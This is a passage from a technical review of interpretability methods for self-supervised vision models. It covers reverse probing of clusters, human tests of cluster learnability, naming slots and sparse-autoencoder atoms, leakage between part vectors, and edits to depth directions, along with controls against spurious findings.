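### Predicting clusters from attributes

An ordinary probe takes a vector and predicts an attribute. Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022), in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, reversed the direction. They grouped the vectors of many images with k-means, described each image by a list of human attributes, and trained a linear classifier to predict the cluster from the list. Their measure is the mutual information between the cluster C and the attributes Y:

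I(C; Y) = H(C) − H(C | Y)

H(C) is the uncertainty about an image's cluster before its attributes are known, and H(C | Y) is the uncertainty once they are known. The second term is hard to compute exactly, so the classifier's average loss on held-out images is used instead. Apart from sampling error, this loss is at least as large as H(C | Y), so the result is a lower bound, which a better classifier would raise.

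For example, suppose a model sorts pictures into four clusters of equal size: red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles. Then H(C) is 2 bits. With labels for colour and shape, a classifier can identify every cluster, so the mutual information is also 2 bits. With labels for shape alone, 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so the mutual information is 1 bit.

An ordinary probe could miss this structure. If red squares are at (0, 0), blue squares at (0, 1), blue circles at (1, 0) and red circles at (1, 1), no straight line separates red from blue. In a similar illustration by Laina and colleagues, the ordinary colour probe did no better than chance. The reverse probe still finds the right cluster from "red" and "square". A model can therefore group red squares together without encoding "red" in a way that a linear probe can read.

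The ordinary probe can also succeed where the reverse probe fails. This happens if colour is easy to read from the vectors but the clusters follow something nobody has labelled. The ordinary probe tests for information about a chosen attribute, while the reverse probe tests how far human attributes explain the model's own grouping.

Laina and colleagues clustered ImageNet images into 1,000 groups for each of many models. The attributes they used covered objects, scenes, materials, textures and photographic style. Apart from ImageNet's own labels, most came from classifiers trained on other labelled datasets. Each model received a reverse-probe score from 0 to 100, and the resulting ranking was similar but not identical to that from ordinary probes. With the same convolutional network, DINO had higher linear-probe accuracy than OBoW, which uses clustering during training (75.3% against 73.8%),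 but a lower reverse-probe score (68.7 against 71.5). With a vision transformer, DINO's reverse-probe score rose to 81.5.

The study also shows which kinds of words are needed. For MoCo-v1, an early self-supervised model, ImageNet labels alone gave a score of 47.7, and adding either scene or material attributes raised it by 2.9 points. For the later MoCo-v3, labels alone gave 67.7, and adding scene or material attributes raised it by only 0.3 and 0.2 points, respectively. The later model therefore groups images more closely by ImageNet's categories, although it never received the labels.

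Clusters that match the same label can still differ. Two clusters from MoCo-v2 both matched the ImageNet label "French horn", and the classifier could separate them well only after it received attributes such as "person".

A low score may mean only that the attribute list lacks the right words. Scores also rise with the number of clusters, so they are comparable between models only when that number is the same.

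### Can people learn a cluster, and does a description convey it?

The earlier study *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning* (Laina, Fong and Vedaldi, 2020) needed no list of attributes because people acted as the classifiers. It used 3,000 clusters from SeLa, which assigns images to clusters during training, and another 3,000 made by applying k-means to MoCo's vectors.

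In the learnability test, participants saw 10 images from a cluster and chose which of two new images belonged with them. The wrong answer was either a random image or one from the most similar cluster. The describability test replaced the 10 images with a short description. In all, 25,829 participants answered about 12,000 different questions.

The table groups clusters by purity, which is 1 if all the images in a cluster share an ImageNet label and lower if the labels are mixed. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

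| Clusters | Examples, random wrong answer | Examples, similar wrong answer | Human description | Automatic description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeLa, purity 0.3–0.4 | 71.8% | 55.3% | 84.2% | 78.7% |
| SeLa, purity 0.5–0.6 | 97.2% | 71.8% | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| SeLa, purity 0.9–1.0 | 98.8% | 72.2% | 98.8% | 97.3% |
| MoCo, purity 0.3–0.4 | 89.8% | 56.8% | 78.3% | 83.7% |
| MoCo, purity 0.5–0.6 | 96.5% | 62.5% | 96.5% | 92.7% |
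| MoCo, purity 0.9–1.0 | 99.2% | 74.8% | 98.5% | 97.3% |
| ImageNet classes | 99.0% | – | 95.6% (class name) | – |

People learned clusters of moderate purity almost as well as ImageNet's classes, so a cluster can make sense to people without matching an existing label. One pair of SeLa clusters separated beach volleyball from indoor volleyball, which share one ImageNet label. For the least pure SeLa clusters, descriptions worked better than examples. Many of these clusters contained blurry or grainy pictures, and the description "low quality photo" makes the common feature clearer than 10 poor photographs of different things do.

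Participants did much worse when the wrong answer came from a similar cluster. The methods produced three times as many clusters as ImageNet has labels, and Laina and colleagues suggest that this split the data too finely. A name that fits one cluster will then often fit similar clusters too.

The automatic descriptions came from a captioning model. For each cluster, the researchers chose the caption s with the lowest value of

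(average distance from s to captions in the cluster) − (average distance from s to captions outside it)

where distance is one minus the cosine similarity of two sentence vectors. The second term counts against captions such as "organism" that would suit many clusters.

A stricter test suggests that these descriptions are still not specific enough. The researchers entered each SeLa description into an image search engine and gave the top 10 pictures to the SeLa model. The model rated a picture retrieved for a cluster as a better match than one retrieved for another cluster 91.2% of the time, but it assigned the picture to the right cluster only 7.9% of the time. Although 7.9% is far above chance with 3,000 clusters, and search results may differ in style from ImageNet, a description can pass the two-way test and still fail to identify its cluster.

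### Are better models easier to understand?

Two-way choices have another weakness, which Colin and colleagues found in an earlier test of single neurons. The test showed people images that activate a neuron strongly and others that activate it weakly, then asked which of two new images would activate it strongly. Colin and colleagues replaced the strong examples with images of middling activation, which should have reduced accuracy to 50%. Participants still scored 60.0% for a convolutional network and 53.6% for a vision transformer, probably because they could rule out an option by recognizing what the neuron does not respond to.

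Their main study therefore gave participants no options to choose from. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on six vision transformers and chose the atoms that mattered most for classifying 559 ImageNet pictures. For each atom, participants saw nine images that strongly activated it, heatmaps and a synthetic image. In one task, they clicked where they expected the atom to be active in a new picture. In the other, they described the atom in a sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 participants.

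| | Labels, Small | Labels, Base | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click score | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Fit of description | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement between people | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

The first two models learned from labels, and SigLIP, like CLIP, learned from images and text. A click on a spot of average activity scores 50, and a click on the most active spot scores 100. Fit is the similarity, computed with CLIP, between a description and the most active parts of the nine images. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same atom.

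The four models trained without class labels, all Base-sized, were more accurate on ImageNet than the Base model trained with labels, but they scored lower on clicking, fit and agreement. Across the six models, these three scores had rank correlations of −0.48 to −0.60 with ImageNet accuracy and −0.54 to −0.77 with segmentation performance, none of them statistically significant. Colin and colleagues conclude that capability and interpretability are largely unrelated, but six models are too few to rule out a moderate negative link. The data do count against the idea that better models are automatically easier to understand.

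The concentration of an atom's activity in one part of the image was a better predictor of the click score, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This is probably because people can see what to describe when the activity is a small bright region, but have to guess when it is diffuse.

The size of the gap depends on the method. When the heatmaps were drawn differently, the Base model trained with labels still scored highest on clicking, but only by 73.8 to DINOv3's 72.4. Choosing atoms by their importance for ImageNet may also have favoured models trained on class labels.

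DINOv2 had the highest confidence but the lowest scores for clicking and agreement. A person who feels sure of an atom's name after looking at its strongest images may therefore be wrong, and agreement between several people is better evidence that the name is right.

### Naming slots with annotations

Describing slots in words requires names for the objects in a picture, and the Neural Slot Interpreter learns to link those names to the slots. In *Neural Slot Interpreters*, Dedhia and Jha (2024) describe each picture with an object-property schema, a structured list with one entry per object. For synthetic scenes, an entry can give the object's colour, shape, material, size and position. For COCO photographs, it gives the object's category and a bounding box.

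The slots come from DINOSAUR, which reconstructs DINO's features. A second network turns each schema entry into a vector, and two further networks project the slots and the entries into a shared space. If u_k is the projected slot k of picture x and v_n is the projected entry n of schema y, their match is

S_xy = Σ_n max_k (u_k · v_n)

The score is the sum of the similarities between each entry and its nearest slot. As in CLIP, training raises the scores of true pairs in a batch and lowers those of false pairs. A reconstruction loss keeps information about the picture in the slots.

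Several entries may share a slot. In a photograph of two dogs, suppose the left dog's entry has dot products of 2.0 and 0.5 with two slots, and the right dog's has 1.8 and 1.6. Both entries are matched to the first slot, where their dot products are highest, for a total score of 3.8. Sharing helps when one slot covers several things, such as bowls and a spoon in one of the COCO pictures, but it also allows a high score without a separate slot for each dog. Dedhia and Jha found that the slots tended to represent broad categories rather than individual objects.

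The Neural Slot Interpreter was tested on retrieving the right schema for a picture and the right picture for a schema. It did better than CLIP and than slots trained to predict the properties of one object each. Its largest gains over the one-object slots were on photorealistic scenes and COCO. CLIP was at a disadvantage because it received the schema as text and, unlike the other methods, had not been trained on schemas. The comparison with the one-object slots is fairer because both methods learned from the annotations. However, retrieval tests the whole picture, so a good result does not show that every word was matched to the right slot.

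The method needs annotated pictures, so the names come partly from outside the representation. On COCO, results stayed strong with 10% of the training data, about 10,000 pictures. Training on the names also changes the slots, so it is hard to tell whether a slot would have stood for "dog" without them. For post-hoc interpretation, it would be safer to freeze the slots first and then use the annotations only to learn which names match which slots.

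### Colour and shape within a slot

A slot named "dog" may also encode that the dog is brown and lying down. In October 2026, Gandhi, Giri and colleagues (2026), in *LINSLOT*, proposed that a slot s is a sum of parts, one for each attribute:

s = Σ_j f_j(c_j) + b

Here c_j is the vector for attribute j, f_j maps it into the slot's space, and b is a constant. If this is right, changing an object from red to blue should move its slot in the same direction whatever the object's shape.

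To test this, the researchers rendered pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute of one object, then subtracted the object's slot in the first picture from its slot in the second. In simple scenes, estimates of the same change from different objects had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 to 0.75, compared with 0.15 to 0.22 for changes in different attributes. On MOVi-C, which has photorealistic objects and backgrounds, the averages were 0.22 and 0.10. Gandhi and colleagues attribute this to slots that cover too much or too little of an object.

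Adding a direction to another object's slot and decoding the result changed the picture as predicted, for example by turning a red object blue. An interpreter can therefore also name a direction by adding it to a slot and seeing what changes in the picture. This requires a decoder that turns slots back into pixels, which DINO doesn't have.

LinSlot divides each slot into parts without using attribute labels. It projects each slot onto a set of learned directions, and 8 or 16 vectors called blocks compete for these projections, much as slots compete for patches. The slots are trained first, then the whole system is trained to rebuild each slot from its blocks. When the researchers swapped single blocks between two objects, the objects exchanged properties such as colour or shape.

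Gandhi and colleagues prove that, for fixed slots and under certain assumptions, the blocks are determined except for their order and a constant shift. The theory therefore can't establish which block represents colour, so researchers have to find out by swapping blocks or comparing them with known attributes. All the evidence comes from rendered scenes, and the model has no blocks for background or lighting, so it is unclear how well the method would separate a real dog's colour from the light falling on it.

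### Turning relations into a report

Once entities have names, a sentence can state a relation between them, such as "the second dog is to the right of the first". *Parsing Visual Latents for Multimodal Spatial Reasoning* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) tests whether such sentences are useful to a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text. Its method, LatentParse, uses frozen patch tokens from CLIP, DINOv3 and VGGT, the model that learned three-dimensional geometry from labelled data.

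A language model acts as an analyst. It receives the question but not the photographs, and it can call tools that measure the tokens in up to four steps:

- To locate an object, CLIP compares patches with its name, and the other two models check which patches belong together.
- To relate two objects, a tool calculates the offset between their centres, their relative size and whether they touch.
- To compare two photographs, a tool matches patches and reports which way the content moved and how many models agree.

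For instance, if the dogs' centres are 30% and 70% of the way across the picture, the offset is 40% of the picture's width to the right. The analyst writes up to six findings and rates the reliability of each. The same language model then starts afresh and answers the question from the photographs and the report.

The tools mostly compare patches within one model, so their results do not depend on the arbitrary choice of axes. The exception is the search for a named object, which relies on CLIP's text space. Even when all three models strongly supported a location, the box was on the right object only 65% of the time, compared with 3% for random boxes of the same size.

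Across three benchmarks, the reports raised the average accuracy of five language models by 0.7 to 2.4 percentage points. The largest gain was on MMSI-Bench, a set of 1,000 questions about several photographs of a scene, where Qwen3.8-27B rose from 34.4% to 39.5%. The effect varied greatly with the type of question:

| Type of question | Questions | Photographs only | Photographs and report |
|---|---|---|---|
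| How the camera moved | 74 | 37.8% | 71.6% |
| Camera and object | 86 | 25.6% | 48.8% |
| Two objects | 94 | 34.0% | 30.9% |
| Object and region | 85 | 37.6% | 37.6% |
| Several steps of reasoning | 198 | 36.4% | 26.3% |

The reports therefore helped with the camera but not with the positions of two objects, the relation closest to "left dog, right dog".

Yang and colleagues also replaced the features to see where the gain came from. Features from another scene gave 33.3%, below the score for photographs alone, so wrong reports can lower the score. Random noise gave 36.6%, which kept 2.2 of the 5.1 points gained, partly because noise produces inconclusive reports that favour answers such as "Cannot be determined". Without the 68 questions that offer such an answer, the overall gain was no longer statistically significant, but the gain on camera questions was.

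These results are weak evidence about self-supervised features in particular. VGGT alone reached 38.5% with an earlier version of the analyst, while DINOv3 alone reached 36.3%. Averaged over the three benchmarks, DINOv3 alone changed the five models' accuracy by −1.3 to +2.3 points.

The researchers read 35 reports on multi-step questions that Qwen had answered correctly without a report but wrongly with one. Fourteen of the reports pointed to a wrong answer, often because a weak match had placed an object in a photograph that did not contain it, or because the analyst had treated left and right in the picture as left and right for someone in the scene. Another 18 left out the relation that the question asked about. When the analyst could also see the photographs, accuracy on multi-step questions recovered from 26.3% to 34.8%, while overall accuracy was almost unchanged at 39.3%.

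## Checking an interpretation against the image

An interpreter can catch errors like the misplaced objects in LatentParse's reports by comparing an entity with what the image shows at its location. Checking what the entity's vector contains takes more work, and checking whether the model uses that content takes even more.

### Where an entity lies

The usual measure of location is intersection over union (IoU), the number of patches that two masks share divided by the number that at least one of them covers:

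IoU(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose a slot covers 60 patches, the object covers 50, and they share 40. Together they cover 60 + 50 − 40 = 70 patches, so the score is 40/70, or about 0.57. A slot that covered 29 of the object's patches and nothing else would score almost the same (29/50 = 0.58). The two slots differ in how much of the slot lies on the object (67% and 100%) and how much of the object the slot covers (80% and 58%), so it helps to report both shares.

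When an image has several objects, the score also depends on how the interpreter pairs masks with objects. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) describes two common rules. Mean IoU pairs each object with a different mask, while mean best overlap pairs each object with the mask that overlaps it most, even if two objects share that mask. If one mask covers exactly two dogs of 30 patches each, its IoU with either dog is 0.5. Mean best overlap is then 0.5, but mean IoU is only 0.25, because the second dog is paired with a mask that covers none of it. *Divide and Conquer* (2026) averages only over pairs with an IoU above 0.5, so a model that outlines one dog with an IoU of 0.9 and misses the other scores 0.9.

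A slot also has an attention mask, which shows the patches it takes information from, and a decoder mask, which shows the patches it helps to rebuild. *Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision* (2025) notes that attention often falls on a small region inside an object while the decoder mask covers nearly all of it. If the attention mask covers 15 of an object's 50 patches and the decoder mask covers 45, the same slot scores 0.3 with the first and 0.9 with the second. *MUFASA* (2026) found that a weaker decoder lowered the decoder-mask scores much more than the attention-mask scores. The attention mask is safer for interpretation because a strong decoder can outline an object well even when the slot captures it poorly.

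High overlap with the attention mask shows where a slot gets its information, but not what that information is, because each token the slot attends to may already contain information about the rest of the scene. Generating an image from a single slot is one way to examine its contents. *Improved Object-Centric Diffusion Learning with Registers and Contrastive Alignment* (2026) reports that this produced mostly texture-like patterns in the model Stable-LSD, although all its slots together reconstructed the image well. Information about one object was probably spread over several slots. But the decoder had never received a single slot on its own during training, which could by itself have degraded the image.

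### What a part's vector contains

Suppose an interpreter averages the patch tokens on a bird's head and calls the result "the head". This name relies on the assumption that the vector for a part mainly encodes the image region that the part covers, which Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) call the locality assumption. Their paper, *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, tests whether part vectors stand for the whole, as one element does in metonymy.

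The test needs photographs in which people have labelled the attributes of particular parts. CUB contains 11,788 bird photographs with labels such as "hooked bill" and "blue wing", and the researchers assigned 248 of these attributes to seven body parts. They also assigned 32 attributes to eight parts for CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 face photographs. They took the part masks from an existing method, PDiscoFormer.

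For each part, they trained a linear probe to predict all the attributes from that part's vector alone. They then calculated part specificity for each annotated part g:

PS_g = (average score on g's attributes from matching parts) − (average score from the other parts)

The score is mean average precision, which is 1 when the probe ranks every picture with an attribute above every picture without it. If the probe scores 0.40 on head attributes using the head's vector and 0.38 using the other parts' vectors, the head's part specificity is the difference, 0.02. The final figure is the average over all parts.

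A low value may mean that information from the head leaked into the wing's vector, or that the head's colour can be predicted from the wing alone because the two match in many birds. To distinguish these explanations, Aniraj and colleagues extracted each part in two ways. Late masking runs the whole image through the frozen model and averages the final tokens inside the mask. Early masking blocks attention between parts in every layer. Natural correlations affect both versions, but only late masking lets information pass from one part to another.

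| Model | Birds, late | Birds, early | Faces, late | Faces, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 0.036 | 0.056 | 0.021 | 0.260 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| CLIPpy | 0.027 | 0.057 | 0.037 | 0.261 |
| DenseSSL | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.036 | 0.257 |
| SelfPatch | 0.047 | – | 0.056 | – |
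| SAM | 0.017 | – | 0.094 | – |

Early masking raised part specificity by a factor of 1.2 to 3.7 on birds and 4 to 15 on faces. SelfPatch and SAM have no class token, so the researchers could not apply early masking to them. The smaller gain on birds makes sense, because a bird's head colour helps to predict its wing colour, while a hat does little to predict a smile. The study classes the last four models in the table as better at keeping information local, but even the best of them scored far below the early-masking values on faces.

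MAE had the smallest ratio on both datasets. It may leak less than the DINO models, but its early-masking values are also the lowest, so its part vectors may be harder for a linear probe to read. Early masking is an imperfect reference because it gives the frozen model a fragment of an image, unlike anything in its training, and the fragment's outline may still reveal something about the whole. The direction of the result is more certain than the exact ratios, since it was the same for all seven models on both datasets.

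Correlated labels are easy to mistake for leakage between slots unless probe results are compared with what the label correlations alone would produce. *Attribute-Conditioned Multimodal Slot Factorization for Controllable Fashion Retrieval* (2026) tested a model with a separate slot for each of four clothing attributes. Probes predicted attributes from slots assigned to other attributes with an average area under the curve of 0.671, where 0.5 is chance. Correlations among the labels alone would have given 0.690, so the slots showed no measurable leakage beyond that.

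Aniraj and colleagues also used chest X-rays, where the same finding can appear in different places. For each finding, they took the part whose vector predicted it most strongly and checked whether that part overlapped the area radiologists had outlined. With RAD-DINO, a model for chest X-rays, the two overlapped in 53% of cases with late masking and 62% with early masking. Any overlap counted, so both figures are lenient estimates of how often the prediction came from the right place.

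Their remedy uses one network to find the parts and a second to process each part separately, so that no information passes between parts. Training on attribute labels adjusts the part masks and the second network together. Part specificity rose from 0.035 to 0.056 on birds and from 0.017 to 0.167 on faces, and the parts matched human annotations much more closely. The separation has to be strict. On the X-rays, the overlap measure rose from 58% to 76% with all-or-nothing masks (trained using gradients from soft masks), but fell to 28% with soft masks that let weak signals through.

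The method processes 143 images per second instead of 310. Accuracy also fell where context had been helping, from 72.0 to 63.5 on faces and from 87.6 to 81.0 on X-rays, but only from 34.7 to 34.2 on birds. Adding the first network's predictions to the second's raised accuracy above the original level on all three datasets. But the first network still leaks, so the combined prediction no longer guarantees that each attribute comes from its own part. The second network is also no longer the frozen self-supervised model. For post-hoc interpretation, early masking is more useful as a test than as a remedy.

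Leakage also affects classifiers that explain a decision by listing evidence from image parts. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) tested such classifiers by encoding each image part in isolation. PDiscoFormer's accuracy on birds fell from 88.8% to 55.9%. Retraining its last layers on isolated parts raised it to 85.1%, so much of the initial drop may reflect unfamiliar input. Their second measure partly avoids this ambiguity. They painted over a part with the image's mean colour and recorded how much evidence the classifier still attributed to it. In five classifiers, 66% to 86% of the evidence remained.

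### When leakage looks like a relation

If two vectors both describe the whole bird, they will be similar even if the model has not compared the two parts. Suppose each vector is the sum of a local piece a and a shared piece g:

v_head = a_head + g, v_wing = a_wing + g

Let the local pieces have length 1 and be at right angles to each other and to g. The cosine similarity of the two vectors is then

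‖g‖² / (1 + ‖g‖²)

Without leakage, g is zero and so is the similarity. If g has length 2, the similarity is 0.8. An interpreter might conclude that the model relates heads to wings, but any two parts of the bird would have the same similarity. Leakage may partly explain why bird heads and bodies were so similar in *RATS!*.

The shared piece is useful evidence that two parts belong to the same object, but it is misleading evidence for claims about the parts themselves, such as "the wing has the same colour as the head". To test such a claim, the interpreter can replace the wing's pixels with those of another bird's wing and check whether the head's vector stays the same.

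Tomczyk and colleagues tested such a swap on their own classifier, which adapts DINOv2 with class labels and encodes each part separately. On the datasets with closely related classes, the new part pointed to the class it came from in 57% to 80% of cases and to the original class in at most 0.5%. The evidence from every other part barely changed.

Isolating parts completely also removes any relation that the model computes through attention between two parts. Tomczyk and colleagues address this by encoding each part alone in the early layers, then letting one pair of parts exchange information in the last few, so the resulting relation can depend only on those two parts. These pairs raised accuracy on birds by 0.8 points overall, and by 2.9 points on the images where single parts were most ambiguous. An interpreter could use the same method to measure a relation in a frozen model.

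### Atoms that are active somewhere else

The "Elsewhere" atoms in DINOv2 are active on the background but depend on the animal. A person might mistake them for "grass" atoms because they are active around the dog and not on it. When Fel and colleagues removed the animal, the atoms' activity on the background disappeared. This is the reverse of leakage, where a vector on the head also describes the wing. The researchers found that "Elsewhere" atoms were among the three most important for several ImageNet classes, including rabbit, fox and cat.

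To find which pixels the activity depends on, they covered random parts of each image and calculated

Γ_i = E[f(x ⊙ m) | m_i = 1]

Here f is the atom's activity, x is the image, m is a random mask and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Γ_i is the average activity over the masks that leave location i visible. With 8,000 masked copies of each image, the highest values of Γ_i were on the animal.

Suppose an interpreter wants to choose between three names for an atom that is active on the lawn around a dog. Edited pictures can separate them, because each name predicts a different pattern:

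| Picture | "Grass" | "No dog here" | "A dog, but elsewhere" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a lawn | Active on the lawn | Active on the lawn | Active on the lawn |
| Same lawn, dog removed | Active everywhere | Active everywhere | Inactive |
| Same dog on sand | Inactive | Active on the sand | Active on the sand |
| Cushion in the dog's place | Active on the lawn | Active everywhere | Inactive |

The original photograph fits all three names. Removing the dog rules out the first two if the activity disappears, and moving the dog to sand confirms that the lawn was not needed. The cushion tests whether the atom depends on a dog or on any prominent object.

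Fel and colleagues describe the atoms as a logical relation: this patch is not the object, but the object exists. Their masks clearly show that the atoms' activity depends on the object, but they don't establish logical negation. The atoms might simply mark patches where the model stores information about the whole picture. That information would be of some use there, because the classifier in the study reads the average of all the patch tokens as well as the class token.

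Such atoms occur in CLIP as well as DINOv2. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) inspected 100 CLIP atoms per layer by hand. At layer 22, about 14% were active away from the pixels that drove them. One atom, which the researchers called "Despair", was most active on a bare patch of floor, but its activity depended on spilled pills and a frowning face.

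Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, traced an atom's activity back to the pixels with an attribution method, which estimates each patch's contribution. To check the estimates, they started from a blank image and restored patches in order of estimated importance. This brought the activity back faster than restoring the patches where the atom was most active. They propose using the traced pixels as the label for a vector. This also works for the class token, which has no location of its own.

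Image edits can also show which visual cues an atom responds to. To test the 100 atoms that matter most for estimating depth, Fel and colleagues blurred images, filtered out coarse or fine detail, strengthened edges and warped the geometry. The atoms fell into three main groups, which responded to perspective lines, to shadows, or to changes between sharp and blurred texture. Many responded to more than one cue, so a one-word name would leave out some of the cues they respond to.

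Interpretations of colour need similar care, because a probe that detects "yellow" in a picture of a banana may be responding to the banana rather than to its colour. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) reports that, in five models including DINOv2 and MAE, a probe can read an object's usual colour from a greyscale photograph and from one in which the object has the wrong colour. If the probe also detects "yellow" in a picture of a blue banana, it is responding to the object.

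### Changing the vectors

Edited images show what an entity responds to. To test whether the model uses it, the interpreter has to edit the vectors. Let h be a token and w a direction of length 1 that a probe uses to read some property. Ablating the direction removes the token's component along it:

h′ = h − (h·w)w

Replacing the component puts in the value from another token, h_other:

h′ = h − (h·w)w + (h_other·w)w

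For example, let w = (0.8, 0.6) and h = (1, 2). The component of h along w is 2, so ablation gives (−0.6, 0.8). If the other token's component is 5, replacement gives (3.4, 3.8). Neither edit changes the part of h at right angles to w. Distributed alignment search, which Lepori and colleagues used to swap colours, is a form of replacement with directions found by training.

Erasing a subspace removes several directions at once. If the columns of V are k orthonormal directions, erasing them from a vector h gives h′ = h − VVᵀh. The directions can come from a probe or from the covariance between the vectors and the property. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) uses the covariance to erase properties from models of brain recordings, then trains a new probe on the erased vectors because a property can survive in directions that the first calculation missed.

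A direction that a probe reads well may still be the wrong one to edit. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) argues that vision networks can encode a concept along one direction while a probe reads it best along another. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) disabled the language-model components that mattered to a probe but not to the output. In one test, the probe's score fell from about 103 to 41, but none of the model's answers changed.

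### Depth and edges

*Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) applied these edits to information about depth, the distance of each patch from the camera, in DINOv2, MAE and iBOT. All three models learned without labels. iBOT combines self-distillation with predicting hidden patches. The table gives the share of depth predictions within a factor of 1.25 of the true value.

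| Model | Linear probe | Small network on each patch | Decoder that combines patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 91.6% | 93.3% | 94.8% |
| iBOT | 82.0% | 83.8% | 85.2% |
| MAE | 60.3% | 63.9% | 70.2% |

The researchers then split the linear probe's weight matrix W into directions by singular value decomposition, W = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are directions in token space, ordered by how strongly the probe's output depends on them. They kept only the tokens' components along the first k directions and passed these to the original probe. With 32 directions, MAE recovered more than 98% of its linear score, while DINOv2 needed at least 64. When they kept random directions, or removed the top ones and kept the rest, the score fell below 18%.

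The last result is weaker than it looks. A linear probe's output depends on the vector only through the probe's weights, so deleting the directions with the largest weights will damage the output whatever the rest of the vector contains. Training a new probe on the remainder would show whether depth can still be predicted from it. There is better evidence that the directions are stable, since training probes on DINOv2 from three random starting points gave nearly the same first 16 directions.

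Zhou and colleagues conclude that MAE spreads depth information over more dimensions than DINOv2, which is hard to reconcile with MAE needing fewer directions to reach its own linear score. Their explanation is that a linear probe recovers only coarse depth from MAE, and the larger gain from combining patches supports this. When they probed DINOv2 layer by layer, the tilt of surfaces was easiest to read at layer 18 of 24, depth at layer 21, and object classes at layer 24. Someone who studies only the last layer could therefore underestimate what the model encodes about space.

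In *From Edges to Depth*, Sanghavi (2026) studied a Base-sized vision transformer trained with ImageNet labels, so his results do not carry over directly to self-supervised models. He trained probes at each layer to detect object boundaries and estimate depth. Boundary detection peaked at layer 5 of 12, with an average precision of 0.833, compared with about 0.60 for an untrained network. The average depth error was lowest at layer 8, at 88 centimetres, compared with roughly 1.1 metres for the untrained network.

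Sanghavi interprets the gap between these peaks as a hierarchy in which edges come before depth. But the depth error was the same at layers 5 and 8 to four decimal places. How early each property appears is better evidence for the order. By layer 3, boundary detection had almost reached its maximum (0.817), while the depth error had fallen only from 1.13 to 1.08 metres.

Ablating the depth probe's direction at layer 8 raised the error from 0.88 to 1.60 metres, while ablating random directions left it unchanged. As Sanghavi acknowledges, this shows that the probe depends on the direction, but not that the model uses depth to classify images.

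His replacement test does involve the model's later layers. For 20 pairs of images with very different depths, he replaced the depth component at one layer and measured how much the predictions of probes at later layers changed. After a change at layer 8, 76% of the effect remained at layer 9 and 18% at layer 12. After a change at layer 1, only 12% remained at layer 2. He concludes that the model partly recomputes depth at each layer. Alternatively, each layer may encode depth along a somewhat different direction, so that the next layer's probe no longer detects the edited component.

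Neither study measured an effect on the model's own task, whereas Li and colleagues recorded DINO's training loss when they shuffled the binding signal. An equivalent test for the depth directions would edit them and measure ImageNet classification in Sanghavi's model, or the original training loss in DINOv2.

### Testing "the handle is part of the mug"

Singal's probe linked handles to mugs, but it had learned from outlines that contained both. An interpreter who wants to claim that a frozen model represents the handle as part of the mug could run these checks in order:

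1. Compare each entity with a hand-drawn outline. The claim fails here if the "handle" entity covers most of the mug or lies just as often on the rim. IoU works for comparing the handle entity with the handle's outline, but not for showing that the handle lies within the mug. A handle of 5 patches inside a mug of 40 has an IoU of only 0.125 with the mug, although all of it lies inside.

2. Encode the handle with attention to the rest of the image blocked, then probe for the handle's own shape and colour. If they can be read only when the body of the mug is visible, the vector does not stand for the handle.

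3. Repaint the body, then restore it and remove the handle. If the handle's vector changes greatly after the repainting, it also describes the body. If the entity stays active after the handle has gone, "handle" is the wrong name.

4. Measure the relation in pictures that match the original except for one fact. If a handle lying detached beside the mug scores as high as an attached one, the relation may be only that handles and mugs occur together. If a spoon touching the mug scores as high, the measure is detecting contact. If the handle of a second mug at the same distance scores as high, it is detecting the category.

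5. Reverse the order of the two entities. A handle is part of a mug, but a mug is not part of a handle, so equal scores in both directions refute the claim that the measure captures "part of". Cosine similarity always fails this check and can support only "belongs with".

6. Replace the component that carries the relation with the one from the detached-handle picture, and run the rest of the model with a frozen segmentation layer on top. The outline of the mug should now leave out the handle, while other objects keep their outlines. If nothing changes, or if a random edit of the same size has the same effect, there is no evidence that later processing uses the relation, even if a probe can read it.

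## Ruling out interpretations that would appear by chance

In the mug test, a random edit of the same size shows how much the outline would change if the chosen direction had nothing to do with handles. Probes, atoms and relations need similar controls, because a convincing result can also come from structure already in the pixels, a probe large enough to learn the task by itself, chance matches among millions of tested pairs, or quirks of a single sparse autoencoder training run.

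### Untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose signal appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many places without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that analyses of neural networks can similarly return an explanation even when the network contains no relevant mechanism.

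The paper collects many such cases. Maps of the pixels that supposedly drive a classifier's decision can look plausible even after the classifier's weights are randomised. Probes recover linguistic properties from random word vectors. Exhaustive searches of toy networks, including random ones, have found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour.

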